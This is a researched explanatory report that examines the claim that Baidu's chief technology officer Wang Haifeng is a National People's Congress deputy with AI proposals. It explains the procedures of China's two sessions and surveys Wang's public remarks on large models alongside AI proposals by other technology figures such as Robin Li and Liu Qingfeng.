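# Wang Haifeng of Baidu and the National People's Congress: what is on record about his AI proposals

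## Is Wang Haifeng a deputy to the National People's Congress?

Wang Haifeng (王海峰) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Baidu, the Beijing company that runs a leading Chinese search engine and develops the ERNIE family of large AI models. No known official record or news report shows that he is a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, although some descriptions of him say he is one and has made proposals on AI at its annual sessions since 2023. His name is missing from a roster of the Beijing delegation, the first place to look. He could in principle have been elected through one of 34 other electoral units, so the evidence counts against the claim but doesn't disprove it.

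Wang took his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at the Harbin Institute of Technology and was chief research scientist at Toshiba's R&D Center before he joined Baidu in 2010. Baidu's profile, *Haifeng Wang*, lists him as vice president in 2013, head of the core search products from 2014 to 2017, senior vice president in 2018 and chief technology officer since May 2019. The profile is undated, so it cannot confirm that he was still chief technology officer in late 2026. He also directs a national engineering research centre for deep learning, and is a fellow and former president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language processing. In 2023 he was a candidate for the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose membership is among the highest honours for an engineer in China. The profile doesn't list him as a member,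 which may mean that he was not elected, but an undated page is weak evidence of that.

### The two bodies and how people enter them

The National People's Congress (NPC) and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) both meet in Beijing each March, and their meetings are known in China as the "two sessions". The NPC is the national legislature, and its deputies pass laws and approve the state budget. The CPPCC gives advice and has no legislative power, and its participants are called members, not deputies. Both bodies began their current five-year terms in March 2023. Company executives can hold seats in either body, and newspapers cover the two together, so it is easy to confuse which one someone belongs to.

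Provincial congresses, not ordinary voters, choose NPC deputies; those congresses are themselves indirectly elected, and the Communist Party controls nominations at every level, according to Wikipedia's *National People's Congress*. The armed forces elect their own delegation, and Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan have separate ones. For the current term, 35 electoral units chose 2,977 deputies between December 2022 and January 2023, according to China Daily (2023). The outgoing NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that acts for the congress between sessions, certified the results on 24 February. It also disqualified three people elected in Hebei, Guangdong and Chongqing. The committee said they lacked "the basic statutory requirements" but did not elaborate, according to NPC Observer's *(Still) Mostly Han Men*.

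Deputies serve part-time and without pay, so they can also work for a company. They do not have to work in the place they represent. Xi Jinping works in Beijing but represents Jiangsu. *Xi unanimously elected NPC deputy* (Cao, 2023) reports that the Party's Central Committee nominated him there and the provincial congress elected him unanimously. Searching only the Beijing delegation therefore cannot rule out that Wang is a deputy.

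The standing committee of the outgoing CPPCC decides the list of new members by consultation, without a vote by any congress. The seats go to the Communist Party, the smaller legal parties, and social and professional sectors such as science or business.

A separate statute, the deputies law, sets out what NPC deputies may do and what state bodies must do for them. The NPC amended it on 11 March 2025, and the changes took effect the next day. *Law on the Delegates to the National People's Congress* (Wei, 2025) sets the old and new texts side by side. In the amended text, as Chongqing Daily (2025) printed it, a deputy's term runs from the first session of one congress to the first session of the next, so terms in the present congress run until March 2028. Deputies must uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. Li Hongzhong (2025) presented the official case for the amendment to the session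 in *关于《中华人民共和国全国人民代表大会和地方各级人民代表大会代表法（修正草案）》的说明*. That case rested largely on Party instructions from the preceding years, including Xi's call in September 2024 for deputies to act as a bridge between the state and the public.

### What becomes of a motion, a suggestion or a proposal

Chinese procedure has three instruments for the two sessions, though English-language reports tend to call them all proposals. They differ in who may use them and in what happens afterward.

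A motion (yi'an) is a proposal for the NPC to do something within its own powers, usually to make or amend a law. A single deputy cannot submit one, because it needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies. The presidium, which runs the session, either puts the motion on the agenda or sends it to an NPC special committee, which later reports to the Standing Committee on how to handle it.

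A motion of this kind rarely starts a law from nothing. More often it adds support for legislation already under way, or helps to get a law into the legislative plan. For example, the NPC Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee's *全国人民代表大会监察和司法委员会关于第十四届全国人民代表大会第一次会议主席团交付审议的代表提出的议案审议结果的报告* (2023) covers 37 motions from the first session of the 14th NPC. Of these, 23 were for five new laws and 14 were for changes to eight existing ones. The committee consulted the courts, the prosecutors and the ministries concerned, contacted deputies by telephone, WeChat and visits, and reviewed the motions one by one on 18 September. It found that 32 of the 37 concerned laws already in the Standing Committee's legislative plans. Seventeen dealt with the same bill, on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors. The Standing Committee adopted the report on 24 October, some seven months after the session.

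A suggestion (jianyi) is the more routine instrument, and the one a technology executive would be more likely to use. A single deputy can write one on almost any matter of public policy, and the congress does not vote on it. The Standing Committee's staff pass it to the ministry or other body responsible, which must answer the deputy within three months, or six if the matter is broad and difficult. A few suggestions each year get closer attention. Under the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度代表工作计划* (2026), the plan for that year's work with deputies, the committee's Party group and council of chairpersons choose the topics on which the leadership will press ministries for results.

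A CPPCC proposal (ti'an) has a similar effect to a suggestion. Members can submit proposals alone or jointly, and parties and sectors can submit them too. The CPPCC's proposals committee screens them and forwards those it accepts to the relevant department, which must reply in writing but does not have to carry out the proposal.

Wang would have to be a deputy to sign a motion or suggestion, but being a deputy would not show that he had submitted anything on AI.

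### The rosters

Wang is one of the most common surnames in China and Haifeng is an ordinary given name, so a 王海峰 on a list of nearly 3,000 people may not be the one from Baidu. The official list also gives few identifying details. OpenSanctions' *Deputies of the National People's Congress*, a dataset drawn from the NPC's website and last processed on 19 October 2026, records each deputy's name and delegation. It adds gender only for women and ethnicity only for members of minorities, because the source marks nobody else. An entry for 王海峰 with neither marked would show only that a Han man of that name represents a certain province. Identifying him as Baidu's chief technology officer would require further evidence, such as a biography or a dated report that names his employer.

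Similar names can also be mistaken for a match. The most recent additions to that dataset include four people surnamed Wang, one of them Wang Haixia. OpenSanctions' *Current members of the Chinese National People's Congress*, a second dataset from the same publisher, draws on Wikipedia rather than the legislature, so a name that appears in both the dataset and Wikipedia has only one source.

Baidu has its headquarters in Beijing, so the city's delegation is the first to check. Beijing's municipal congress elected 53 deputies on 19 January 2023. Wang Haifeng is not on a volunteer-compiled roster of the delegation, which lists six people surnamed Wang: a vice-minister, the manager of a motorway toll office, a director of the State Oceanic Administration, a railway construction manager, a former president of Tsinghua University and the director of the National Museum. The delegation does include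 people who work in technology, such as Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, and Dong Jin, an AI scholar who heads a research institute for edge computing.

The roster has 54 names, but two of those deputies transferred from the Anhui and Hebei delegations, which leaves 52 for the 53 people elected. One deputy may have been left off the list or may have left since. That deputy probably isn't Wang, the chief technology officer of one of the city's largest internet companies, but the count doesn't rule it out.

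Membership fell from 2,977 in 2023 to 2,878 by 2026 through removals, resignations and deaths. Wang is not among the known departures or the winners of three known by-elections, which filled seats for Jilin, Shanxi and Shanghai. If he has a seat, he most probably won it in the original elections and in a province other than the one where his company is based. Xi's case shows that this is possible, but Xi was a central Party nominee, and nothing comparable is known about Wang.

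Baidu's profile of him does not mention the NPC either. The omission proves little, since companies can leave an unpaid political post out of a page meant for investors. Still, the page lists him as the founding chair of a regional chapter of a scholarly society, and a seat in the national legislature seems at least as worth listing.

### Reports from the sessions

Press coverage ought to be a better test than the rosters, because Chinese newspapers identify people at the two sessions in a fixed order, with the political title first, then the employer and post, then the name. In a page of session interviews for an electronics trade paper, Zhang, Qi and Lu (2023) introduce the president of Xi'an Technological University, an official of a Jiangsu testing institute and the general manager of the electronics group Changhong as NPC deputies (全国人大代表), and the chief executive of the technology group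 Newland as a CPPCC member (全国政协委员). The interviews cover connected cars, supply chains, battery recycling and digital identity, which are close to the subjects Wang would have discussed. If he were a deputy and had talked to reporters about a suggestion on AI, the story would very likely have begun "NPC deputy and Baidu chief technology officer Wang Haifeng".

Searches that pair his name with the title of deputy bring up no such story. They lead to his employer, Robin Li (Li Yanhong), Baidu's founder, chairman and chief executive. What they yield for the individual sessions is uneven:

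| Session | What turned up |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | The trade-paper interviews with three deputies and one CPPCC member, none of them Wang |
| 2024 | No report on Wang as a deputy |
| 2025 | An article by Robin Li on the government's work report, and no report on Wang as a deputy |
| 2026 | No report on Wang as a deputy |

These results come from general searches and a few sample pages, not a full review of each year's coverage, and could easily have missed a short item in a provincial paper. Many deputies also attend for five years without making national news. The absence of reports would therefore be stronger evidence that Wang was not a prominent voice on AI at the sessions than that he was not a deputy.

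Baidu can appear in coverage of the sessions even if nobody from the company holds a seat. In March 2025, the *People's Daily* website published a signed article by Robin Li, *紧抓AI智能体爆发元年机遇 推动新质生产力加快发展*, responding to the premier's annual work report. The technology news site that reprinted it gave only his company titles. A reader who saw the article during the sessions, among interviews with deputies, could assume Li was a deputy.

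### Technology executives in 2023

China Daily's *Two sessions* (2022), a round-up of ideas from technology entrepreneurs, described Li as a CPPCC member and reported his proposal on driverless cars. When the new rosters came out in early 2023, the press noticed that several of the best-known internet founders were no longer on them. They included Pony Ma of Tencent, who had been an NPC deputy, and William Ding of the games company NetEase and Li, who had both been on the CPPCC. Much of the coverage read their departure as a sign that official favour had moved from consumer internet companies towards chipmakers and other producers of advanced technology.

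The figures for the whole congress are a reason for some caution about that reading. Only 797 of the 2,977 deputies had served in the previous congress, China Daily reported, so nearly three-quarters of the seats changed hands and an individual departure needs no special explanation. The share of technical personnel rose by less than one percentage point, to 21.3 per cent (634 deputies), and that category includes doctors and teachers as well as engineers. A chief technology officer with a doctorate would have fitted the trend that reporters described. This makes the claim about Wang plausible and may partly explain why it circulates, but it is not evidence that he was elected.

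Even reliable outlets can confuse the two bodies. Reuters placed Lei Jun on the CPPCC, but Beijing's government and the roster of the city's delegation both list him as an NPC deputy. The claim about Wang could be a similar mistake. Someone may have remembered that a Baidu executive used to make proposals at the two sessions, but misremembered which executive and which body. The claim would make just as much sense if a different person named 王海峰 were a deputy. Both explanations are conjecture because the origin of the claim is unknown.

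## What has Wang Haifeng said about developing and governing AI?

There is no known motion, suggestion or proposal by Wang at the two sessions. His known statements on AI come from conferences, Baidu's product launches and an interview with a UN agency. Most of them are about building large models and getting companies to use them. He has said very little about governing AI. The closest he came was at a forum in October 2024, where he said AI development should put people first and serve good ends.

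These statements come from news reports and company write-ups, none of which is a full transcript. For several talks in 2024, the source is an English summary of Baidu's own account, so the wording is not his.

### AI as an industrial product

Wang's main argument is that AI has reached the stage where companies can mass-produce it. He made the case most fully in a conference speech at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 21 September 2023, according to 环球网's *百度CTO王海峰:知识增强大语言模型具备人工智能的四项基础能力* (2023), a report on the website of the Global Times newspaper. The Ministry of Science and Technology helped organise the conference and its minister spoke there, so policymakers were part of Wang's audience, but the speech was not a submission to the legislature.

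Wang began his argument with how general AI has become, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI*, one of the English summaries of his talk at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference on 14 June 2024. Early AI systems followed rules written by hand, which statistical machine learning replaced with patterns learned from data. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, then let one kind of network handle many different problems. With large models, the trained model can be reused as well as the design. Wang gave the example of language processing, where engineers used to build separate models for splitting text into words, parsing, translation, question answering and dialogue. One large language model can now do all of these jobs.

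If one kind of network works for many problems, engineers can also share one set of tools. Wang describes these tools in terms borrowed from manufacturing. They are standardised because the same software runs on different makers' chips and developers use models in much the same way each time. They are automated because software handles much of the work from training a model to putting it into service. They are modular because a company can pick a ready-made model from a library instead of starting from scratch. His main example is PaddlePaddle, Baidu's platform. At the Zhiyuan conference he said that the mechanical, electrical and information revolutions had all shown these features, and concluded that AI was entering mass production too. 环球网 traces the idea to a statement he made in 2019.

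Large models complicate this, because most companies can't afford to make one. Wang described the obstacles at the annual conference of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, where he is a vice-chairman, held in Zhuhai from 31 March to 2 April 2023. 环球网's *百度CTO王海峰:文心一言落地水到渠成,带来三大产业机会* (2023) reports him saying that the models are big and hard to train, that they need a lot of fast computing, and that the data is vast and uneven in quality. He proposed that companies strong in algorithms, computing and data train the models and offer them to everyone else through an easy-to-use platform.

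At Tsinghua, and again at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 9 November 2023, he compared this arrangement to a chip foundry, which makes chips for many other companies. His slogan for it was "centralised production, platform application" (集约化生产,平台化应用).

In Zhuhai he also described the industry he expected to develop around such platforms. Cloud companies would sell access to models as a service, a second group would adapt general models to particular industries, and a third would build applications for text, images, video and so on. Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Highlights Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model* records that he returned to the model-as-a-service idea at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that May. As evidence that the approach worked, he cited 11 industry models that Baidu had built with partners in fields such as energy, finance and aerospace.

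Wang did not turn any of this into a request to the government. His views seem to favour leaving the training of general models to a few well-equipped companies and putting public effort into helping other organisations use them, rather than having every province or ministry train its own. In Wuzhen he came close to saying something like this about China as a whole. *百度CTO王海峰:大模型加速产业智能化* (刘 and 李, 2023) reports him as saying that the country's advantages were the size of its industries and the range of settings in which they could apply AI, and that it could build on these advantages with models for particular industries. Baidu would be one of the few companies training general models, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

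He left much unargued. A chip foundry makes chips to its customers' designs, whereas a company like Baidu designs and makes the model itself, and sells applications that may compete with its customers' products. In the known accounts of his talks, he doesn't address what happens if customers come to depend on one provider, or who is responsible when an error in the underlying model ends up in a bank's or a power company's system. The 11 industry models show that partners were willing to work with Baidu, but not that the arrangement was cheaper or better than the alternatives.

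His only known comments on specific government policies are older. In WIPO's *A Chinese Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the UN agency for intellectual property, he said AI had been part of China's national strategic plan since 2016. He said government policies covered funding, intellectual property, training and international cooperation, and directed resources towards using AI in the real economy. He did not criticise these policies or ask for new ones. The interview is undated, but the latest event he mentions is from March 2017 and he doesn't discuss large models, so it is better evidence of his earlier views than his current views.

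### The four abilities and general AI

Wang also thinks large language models bring "the dawn" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, because they have all four of AI's basic abilities and keep improving at them. At Tsinghua he listed these abilities as understanding, generation, logic and memory, and said that the stronger they are, the closer a system is to AGI. More complex skills such as writing, programming and planning draw on the four in different proportions. Solving an exam problem, for example, means reading the question, remembering relevant facts, working out the answer and writing it down. By June 2024 he had replaced "logic" with "reasoning" in his list.

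In Wuzhen he said that ERNIE 4.0, then Baidu's newest model, had improved nearly three times as much in logic as in understanding, and more than twice as much in memory as in understanding, 刘 and 李 report. Without the starting scores, these comparisons of gains don't show how good the model was at logic, and a weak ability often has more room to improve.

It is also unclear why these four abilities should be enough. They don't include learning from small samples at low energy cost, which Wang had called one of the biggest challenges for AI in the WIPO interview. He may think that large models have made it less important, or that it falls under one of the four, but the accounts of his later talks contain no explanation. They also don't include a level of ability at which a system would count as general.

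Wang's view of how near AGI is has varied a little. In Zhuhai he said that AI would never be quite the same as human intelligence, just as an artificial satellite will never be the same as the Moon. He also said that AI had matched or passed people in some abilities, so AGI had to some extent already arrived. He added that the label mattered less than whether AI brought people value. His later talk of a "dawn" seems to put AGI further off, but the two views are compatible if AGI is a matter of degree.

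From late 2023 he gave more attention to agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. At Baidu's Create conference on 16 April 2024 he called them an important direction that would lead to many more applications, according to 环球网's *王海峰称百度500万AI人才培养目标已提前达成* (2024). He said Baidu trains an agent by first giving a base model examples of how to think through a task, then teaching it which actions are preferable, and finally using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to help it reflect on results. In a demonstration, a user asked what to pack for a business trip, and the agent looked up the weather, plotted the temperatures with a code tool and suggested clothes.

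### Computing power and data

In both June and October 2024, Wang said that the scaling law, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers increase their size and training data, would hold for several more years. His known remarks on computing capacity are about using it efficiently, although his prediction would seem to imply that China needs much more of it. He is not known to have commented on chip export controls, public funding for data centres or electricity supply.

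Wang cited many efficiency figures, most of them comparisons with ERNIE Bot at its launch in March 2023. In Wuzhen he said joint work on ERNIE and PaddlePaddle had made training 3.6 times as efficient and improved inference (running a trained model to answer users) more than 50-fold. By April 2024 the figures were 5.1 and 105 times. The reports don't include the hardware or model sizes used in these comparisons, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from better software.

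He also said in April 2024 that Baidu's "effective training rate" was 98.8 per cent. This is probably the share of time the computers spend on useful training rather than waiting or recovering from faults. A high rate does not mean that the chips are running near their full capacity. Baidu (2025) reported that one large ERNIE 4.5 model used 47 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity during training.

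The table gives the main adoption and speed figures from his talks and from Baidu. All are company figures for the date shown.

| Date and occasion | ERNIE Bot users | PaddlePaddle and ERNIE developers | Organisations served | Inference compared with launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 September 2023, Tsinghua | not given | 8 million | 220,000 | over 30 times |
| 9 November 2023, Wuzhen | 70 million | 8 million | 220,000 | over 50 times |
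| 16 April 2024, Baidu Create | 200 million | 12.95 million | 244,000 | 105 times |
| 12 November 2024, Baidu World | 430 million | 18.08 million | 430,000 | not given |
| 9 September 2025, Wave Summit | not given | 23.33 million | 760,000 | not given |

The April 2024 user figure was cumulative, so it includes people who tried ERNIE Bot once and never came back. The other figures may be cumulative too, and some may have been out of date when Wang gave them. In late October 2024 he said there were 300 million users, and three weeks later, according to 环球网's *百度文心大模型技术再升级* (2024), he said there were 430 million. It seems unlikely that 130 million people joined in between.

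When discussing data, Wang has mostly talked about quality. In the WIPO interview he said that data and suitable uses were the more critical factors in getting AI from research to the market. In Zhuhai he listed uneven data quality among the obstacles to large models, and at Tsinghua he said Baidu had improved ERNIE partly by choosing and balancing its data sources. He added that, with the same amount of data and the same model size, a model trained only on Chinese was better at generating text than a multilingual one but worse at understanding and logic. Privacy, copyright and the sharing of government data don't come up in the known accounts.

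### Training people

In 2020, Baidu set a target of training five million people in AI within five years. Wang announced at the Create conference in April 2024 that it had met the target, and by that November 环球网 put the total at 5.92 million. The reports don't define what counts as AI talent. A total that large probably includes many people who took a short course as well as specialists. China Daily (2025) reported Robin Li's announcement in Wuhan on 25 April that the company would train another 10 million people over five years.

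Wang's approach to training people relies on companies and universities working together. He told WIPO that Chinese universities were catching up with the best in the world, and gave part of the credit to companies such as Baidu that ran training programmes and joint laboratories with them.

He also thinks AI will reduce the skill that some work requires. In April 2024 he said that a coding agent would let anyone do what only programmers could do before, while professional programmers would use an AI assistant to write better code faster. He said that assistant, Comate, was then generating 27 per cent of new code. He told WIPO that AI could complement existing workers, make them more productive and give rise to new industries, but he did not discuss job losses there.

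### False output, ethics and control

Wang's most specific statements on safety concern models that state false information as fact. His main remedy is retrieval, in which the model looks up relevant material before it answers. In Zhuhai, he presented retrieval as one of ERNIE Bot's strengths and showed the bot correctly answering questions about a new Chinese deep-space radar. At Baidu World in Shanghai on 12 November 2024, he described a newer version of the method that improves understanding the request, finding material and writing the answer together. Baidu had also extended retrieval to images, so the system could consult reference pictures of things it needed to draw accurately.

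On 9 September 2025 Wang launched ERNIE X1.1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and said its factuality was 34.8 per cent better than its predecessor's. 环球网's *百度宣布文心X1.1深度思考模型上线 事实性比文心X1提升34.8%* (2025) covered the launch. Baidu gave the same figure in a press release without the scores behind it, so the figure doesn't show how often the model is correct. A rise from 40 to 54 per cent correct would be an improvement of about that size, and so would a rise from 70 to 94 per cent.

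On the same day, the University of Hong Kong's business school (2025) published a test of how well 37 Chinese and American models avoid false output when working in Chinese. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and second. ByteDance's Doubao models led the Chinese group but were well behind the best models, which suggests that any ERNIE model in the test was well behind too. X1.1 had only just come out and was probably not included. Baidu said that X1.1 was on par with GPT-5 overall, but this test can't settle that claim because it covered only false output in Chinese.

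Wang also said in Wuzhen that Baidu's agents turned their thinking partly into a "white box", meaning that a user could see some of the steps. This helps a user catch a bad plan, though the visible steps may not fully explain what an agent does. In the same talk he described agents that carry out tasks reliably and keep learning from their surroundings. The report of the talk doesn't mention how people would supervise an agent that changes in this way.

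Wang attended a special session on AI governance and international trust at a forum that the China Association for Science and Technology held in Beijing from 22 to 24 October 2024. Despite the session's topic, he spoke mainly about AI in science, the approach of AGI, agents and the uses of ERNIE, according to a short summary, Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights from Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng*. He ended by saying that AI development should be people-centred, follow the principle of "AI for good" and be driven by innovation, which almost anyone in the industry could agree with. The summary contains no proposal for a law, a safety test or a regulator, but it may have left out details.

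Some of Baidu's corporate statements go further than Wang's own. In January 2023 its research arm, which he headed, published ten technology trends for the year, including explainable AI as a basis for trust and computing methods that protect privacy. Tsinghua University's *Baidu Research Unveils Top 10 Tech Trends for 2023* quotes Wang only on how AI was becoming easier to use and more effective. The call for legal frameworks and risk prevention in China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023) came from Robin Li, not Wang.

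Searches found no statement by Wang on content control, the regulation of large models or the possible loss of human control over AI. He may have views on these subjects that he has not made public, or the searches may have missed his statements.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The ERNIE X1.1 launch in September 2025 is also the most recent known time Wang spoke publicly about AI. He spoke more narrowly than in 2023, explaining that Baidu had used reinforcement learning to improve general tasks and agent tasks together, and had repeatedly trained the model on data that it generated itself. 环球网's account doesn't include the comparison with industrial revolutions. This is weak evidence that he had lost interest in the broader argument, because it is natural to talk about the product at a product launch.

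Baidu's business had moved somewhat away from the foundry idea by then. It released ten ERNIE 4.5 models as open source on 30 June 2025 and another at the September event. The company still does the expensive training, as Wang had proposed, but customers can now download these models and use them without going through its platform. Wang's view of this change is unknown.

No statement by him from 2026 has turned up. In a notice of 1 July, published in the business outlet Caijing (2026), Baidu named Sun Tianxiang as the new head of research on foundation models (the general models on which applications run) and Jia Lei as head of the department for applied models. The notice did not mention Wang or whom the two report to, so it doesn't show whether his role had changed. Baidu released a preview of ERNIE 5.5 Flash at Baidu World on 12 November 2026. According to Xinhua (2026), the main theme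 of chief executive Li's speech was how companies should reorganise around AI.

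## What did other technology figures propose on AI at the two sessions?

Technology executives with seats in the NPC or the CPPCC have mostly asked for public money, computing power, data and rules that would help them sell their products. Fewer proposals deal with fraud, security or ethics. Press reports usually list the specific requests and sometimes give the proposal's title. A report of a proposal by Wang would probably do the same. Policies on the same subject followed several of the proposals, but there is little evidence that the proposals caused them.

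### Robin Li of Baidu

Robin Li, Wang's employer at Baidu, sat on the CPPCC until 2023. In March 2015 he asked the government to set up a "China Brain" project to develop AI, according to Meng's *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology* (2015). 环球网 reported that he likened it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in a speech at that year's session. He wanted the state to lead and fund the project, which would include a shared platform of several hundred thousand servers where participants could use common data and test their models. Research groups would compete for support, instead of officials picking the winners in advance.

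By March 2017 his requests were more practical. He asked for preferential policies, data sharing and support for projects, and gave examples of what AI could then do, including a national database to match the faces of missing children with those of children found later, and traffic lights that adjust to traffic. Weeks earlier, China's main planning agency had nominated Baidu to lead a national laboratory for deep learning, according to He Wei's *Harness AI to help tackle tough issues, says Baidu's Li* (2017).

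In 2018 Li called for a national investment fund for self-driving vehicles, clear criteria for which vehicles could operate, and licences for companies that met them. He also wanted tax and funding advantages for companies that opened their AI platforms to others, and subsidies for people who bought intelligent vehicles. Baidu had an obvious interest in all of this. China Daily's *Baidu's Li calls for investment fund to boost self-driving sector* (2018) reported that the company aimed to mass-produce self-driving minibuses by that July and launch self-driving cars in 2019. Li argued that the pace of innovation depends partly on whether policy keeps up with the technology. That is reasonable, and a company trying to put such vehicles on the road is well placed to know which rules get in the way, though less well placed to judge how safe the vehicles should be before they get a licence.

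His three proposals in 2019 were all about AI, covering ethics, transport and electronic medical records. On ethics, he wanted the government to bring together experts from different fields, AI companies, users and the public to do research and set an overall direction. According to China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019), he also said people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because it had not reached that stage and never would.

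The part about surpassing humans has held up poorly, since by late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. AI does not dominate humans, but seven years is too short to test a claim that it never will. Li's view may also explain why the reported ethics proposal addressed public wellbeing and the healthy growth of the industry, but not how to keep control of systems more capable than people.

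In 2020 Li asked for faster construction of AI infrastructure, meaning chips, cloud services, development platforms, deep-learning software and general algorithms. He wanted more industries to use open-source deep-learning platforms under Chinese control, a description that fits Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Fan (2020), in *Baidu chief calls for greater use of AI, 5G in more sectors*, also reported that Li proposed an opt-out for personal information collected during the COVID-19 outbreak, along with standards for collecting, storing and using such data in special circumstances. The benefit to Baidu is less obvious here.

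The next year he told Beijing Review about proposals on self-driving vehicles, smart devices for elderly care, information sharing, and new university courses and vocational training in AI (Zhao, *Baidu CEO on how technology is changing the world*, 2021). He also described Baidu's smart speaker as popular with the elderly. At his last session, in March 2022, he asked for pilot zones where fully driverless vehicles could operate and for a faster revision of the road traffic safety law. China Daily reported that he also proposed "green AI", which meant using green electricity and better algorithms to cut emissions from data centres.

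If Wang had made proposals as a deputy, they could easily have covered the same ground, since his talks share several of these themes.

### Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek

Liu Qingfeng is probably the closest real example of what Wang is said to be. He chairs the speech recognition and AI company iFlytek, and by 2023 he was in his fifth consecutive term as an NPC deputy. He made his proposals that March, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

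Liu said that Chinese organisations had released a series of large models but that a significant gap remained between them and ChatGPT, according to Ma's *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* (2023). In an interview with the China Securities Journal (2023), he gave the technical reason that developers in China had not yet made the full sequence of training steps work. Those steps are training a general model on broad data, training it further on examples of tasks, and then using people's judgements of its answers to improve it.

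He wanted leading companies to head the research, with universities as partners, and the state to supply them by investing in a public computing platform and building a national data platform. He also argued that the models had to run on Chinese computing hardware, storage and operating systems for development to continue securely over the long term. Wang isn't known to have asked the state for either platform.

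At the same session Liu suggested requiring local clinics to have AI software that warns doctors in real time about possible misdiagnoses, missed diagnoses and wrong prescriptions. He said iFlytek's system had served 56,000 doctors at local clinics and offered more than 560 million diagnostic suggestions. These figures show that doctors had access to the system, but not how often it was right or how often they followed its suggestions. The requirement would have created a very large market for iFlytek.

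In March 2024 Liu called for a national development plan for general AI that would build on the government's 2017 AI plan. China Trade News (2024) reported that it would cover domestic computing, open data, testing standards, basic research, training, law and ethics. Liu was speaking to reporters after the session's opening meeting, where the government's work report had announced an "AI Plus" initiative to develop AI and apply it more widely, as the Global Times also reported. He used the phrase "AI Plus" himself. Deputies often adopt the government's wording, which makes it harder to tell who influenced whom.

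By 2026 Liu was asking for more regulation. According to the China Securities Journal (2026), he proposed entry standards for AI family-doctor and health-assistant products, with requirements for data security and accuracy, continuous monitoring of results and clear rules on responsibility. He also wanted the public health system to include AI services, which would have expanded the market for them.

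### Computing, talent and safety in 2025 and 2026

Press coverage of Lei Jun's 2025 suggestions to the NPC is complete enough to show that they were formal suggestions and not just remarks to a reporter. China Electronics News (2025) reported that the Xiaomi founder submitted five on 4 March, and printed all their titles. One was about "AI face-swapping and voice imitation", the use of AI to fake a person's appearance or voice. In another, Lei asked for faster mass production of self-driving cars. He wanted regions to recognise each other's road tests by the end of 2025, insurers to offer dedicated policies before 2026, and the state to write national laws clarifying the cars' legal status.

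It is often unclear whether remarks about AI were part of a formal proposal. In the same issue, Xiao Xinguang, a CPPCC member who founded the cybersecurity company Antiy, discussed large models in an interview that did not mention a formal proposal. He described three risks and a defence for each. Attackers can use models to automate their work, but defenders can also use them to respond faster. The computing systems behind the models become targets, but because they are new, engineers can build security into them from the start. Models can produce fakes that trick the people operating a system, but they can also help detect fakes.

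Building security in from the start only helps if companies pay for it before an attack, and a detector that works on current fakes may miss newer ones. Xiao partly addressed this by saying that planners should set aside resources for security while a technology is still developing. His company sells security products, so he would gain from such spending.

Zhou Hongyi, another CPPCC member and the founder of the security company 360, went further in 2026 and called for using AI to govern AI. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) reported that he wanted support for companies to develop AI agents for critical infrastructure that would deal with software vulnerabilities and trace attacks. The article does not cover how people would check the agents' decisions.

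Deng Zhonghan, a chip engineer on the CPPCC, raised the problem of false output. He told the China Securities Journal that models choose the most probable answer without really understanding the subject, which could be fatal in critical tasks. Wang's remedy for false output was retrieval, while Deng pointed to a processor his team is designing to imitate human cognition. The interview contains no test results for the processor.

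The computing proposals mostly concern where capacity is and who can use it. Lian Yuming, the head of a Beijing urban-development institute and a CPPCC member, said in 2026 that China had too much low-end general computing power and too little high-end capacity for AI. Data centres in the west were underused while industries in the east ran short, partly because sending data between them was slow and expensive. China Daily's *Call to optimize computing power network* (2026) reported that he wanted lower network fees, a single scheduling system to share capacity across the country, and closer joint planning of data centres and clean power. Better scheduling would help use the idle capacity, but it would not produce the advanced chips that are in short supply.

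Yang Jianyu, an NPC deputy who runs China Mobile's Zhejiang branch, focused on electricity. He said a medium-sized AI data centre with 5,000 racks uses as much power as 100,000 households, and suggested moving more power-hungry training work to the west, the China Securities Journal reported.

Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed in 2025 that local governments hire people with experience of applying large models. They would build customised systems for selected companies free of charge, according to 中青报 (2025), the China Youth Daily. Zhang wanted to address the shortage of specialists and the high cost to companies of using models. A city could test the proposal by counting how many companies still used the systems a year later, which makes it more concrete than a general call to train more people.

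Wang Jian, an AI expert and CPPCC member who founded Alibaba's cloud business, also spoke at the 2026 sessions and discussed AI and jobs in an interview with China Daily. Someone could confuse him with Wang Haifeng, but nothing shows that the claim about Wang Haifeng began that way.

### Do these proposals affect policy?

When Li and Pony Ma of Tencent lost their seats in 2023, Bloomberg wrote that they had championed key policies that Beijing later adopted, but it did not name the policies. It also said both men had sat on the country's "supreme legislative body", although Li sat on the CPPCC.

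China Brain is probably the best case for Li's influence. He proposed it in 2015, the government then began a three-year AI programme that ran to 2018, and in 2017 it published its national AI plan. Li may have persuaded officials, but the sequence would look the same if he and they were responding to the same events. His speech cited American and European spending on AI and brain research, which officials could see for themselves. By 2016 Liu was also calling for AI to become part of national strategy.

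Such matches are even less informative because there are so many proposals. In 2025, central government departments handled 8,754 suggestions from NPC deputies and 4,868 CPPCC proposals, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026). With more than 13,000 a year, almost any new policy will resemble something a deputy or member had already asked for.

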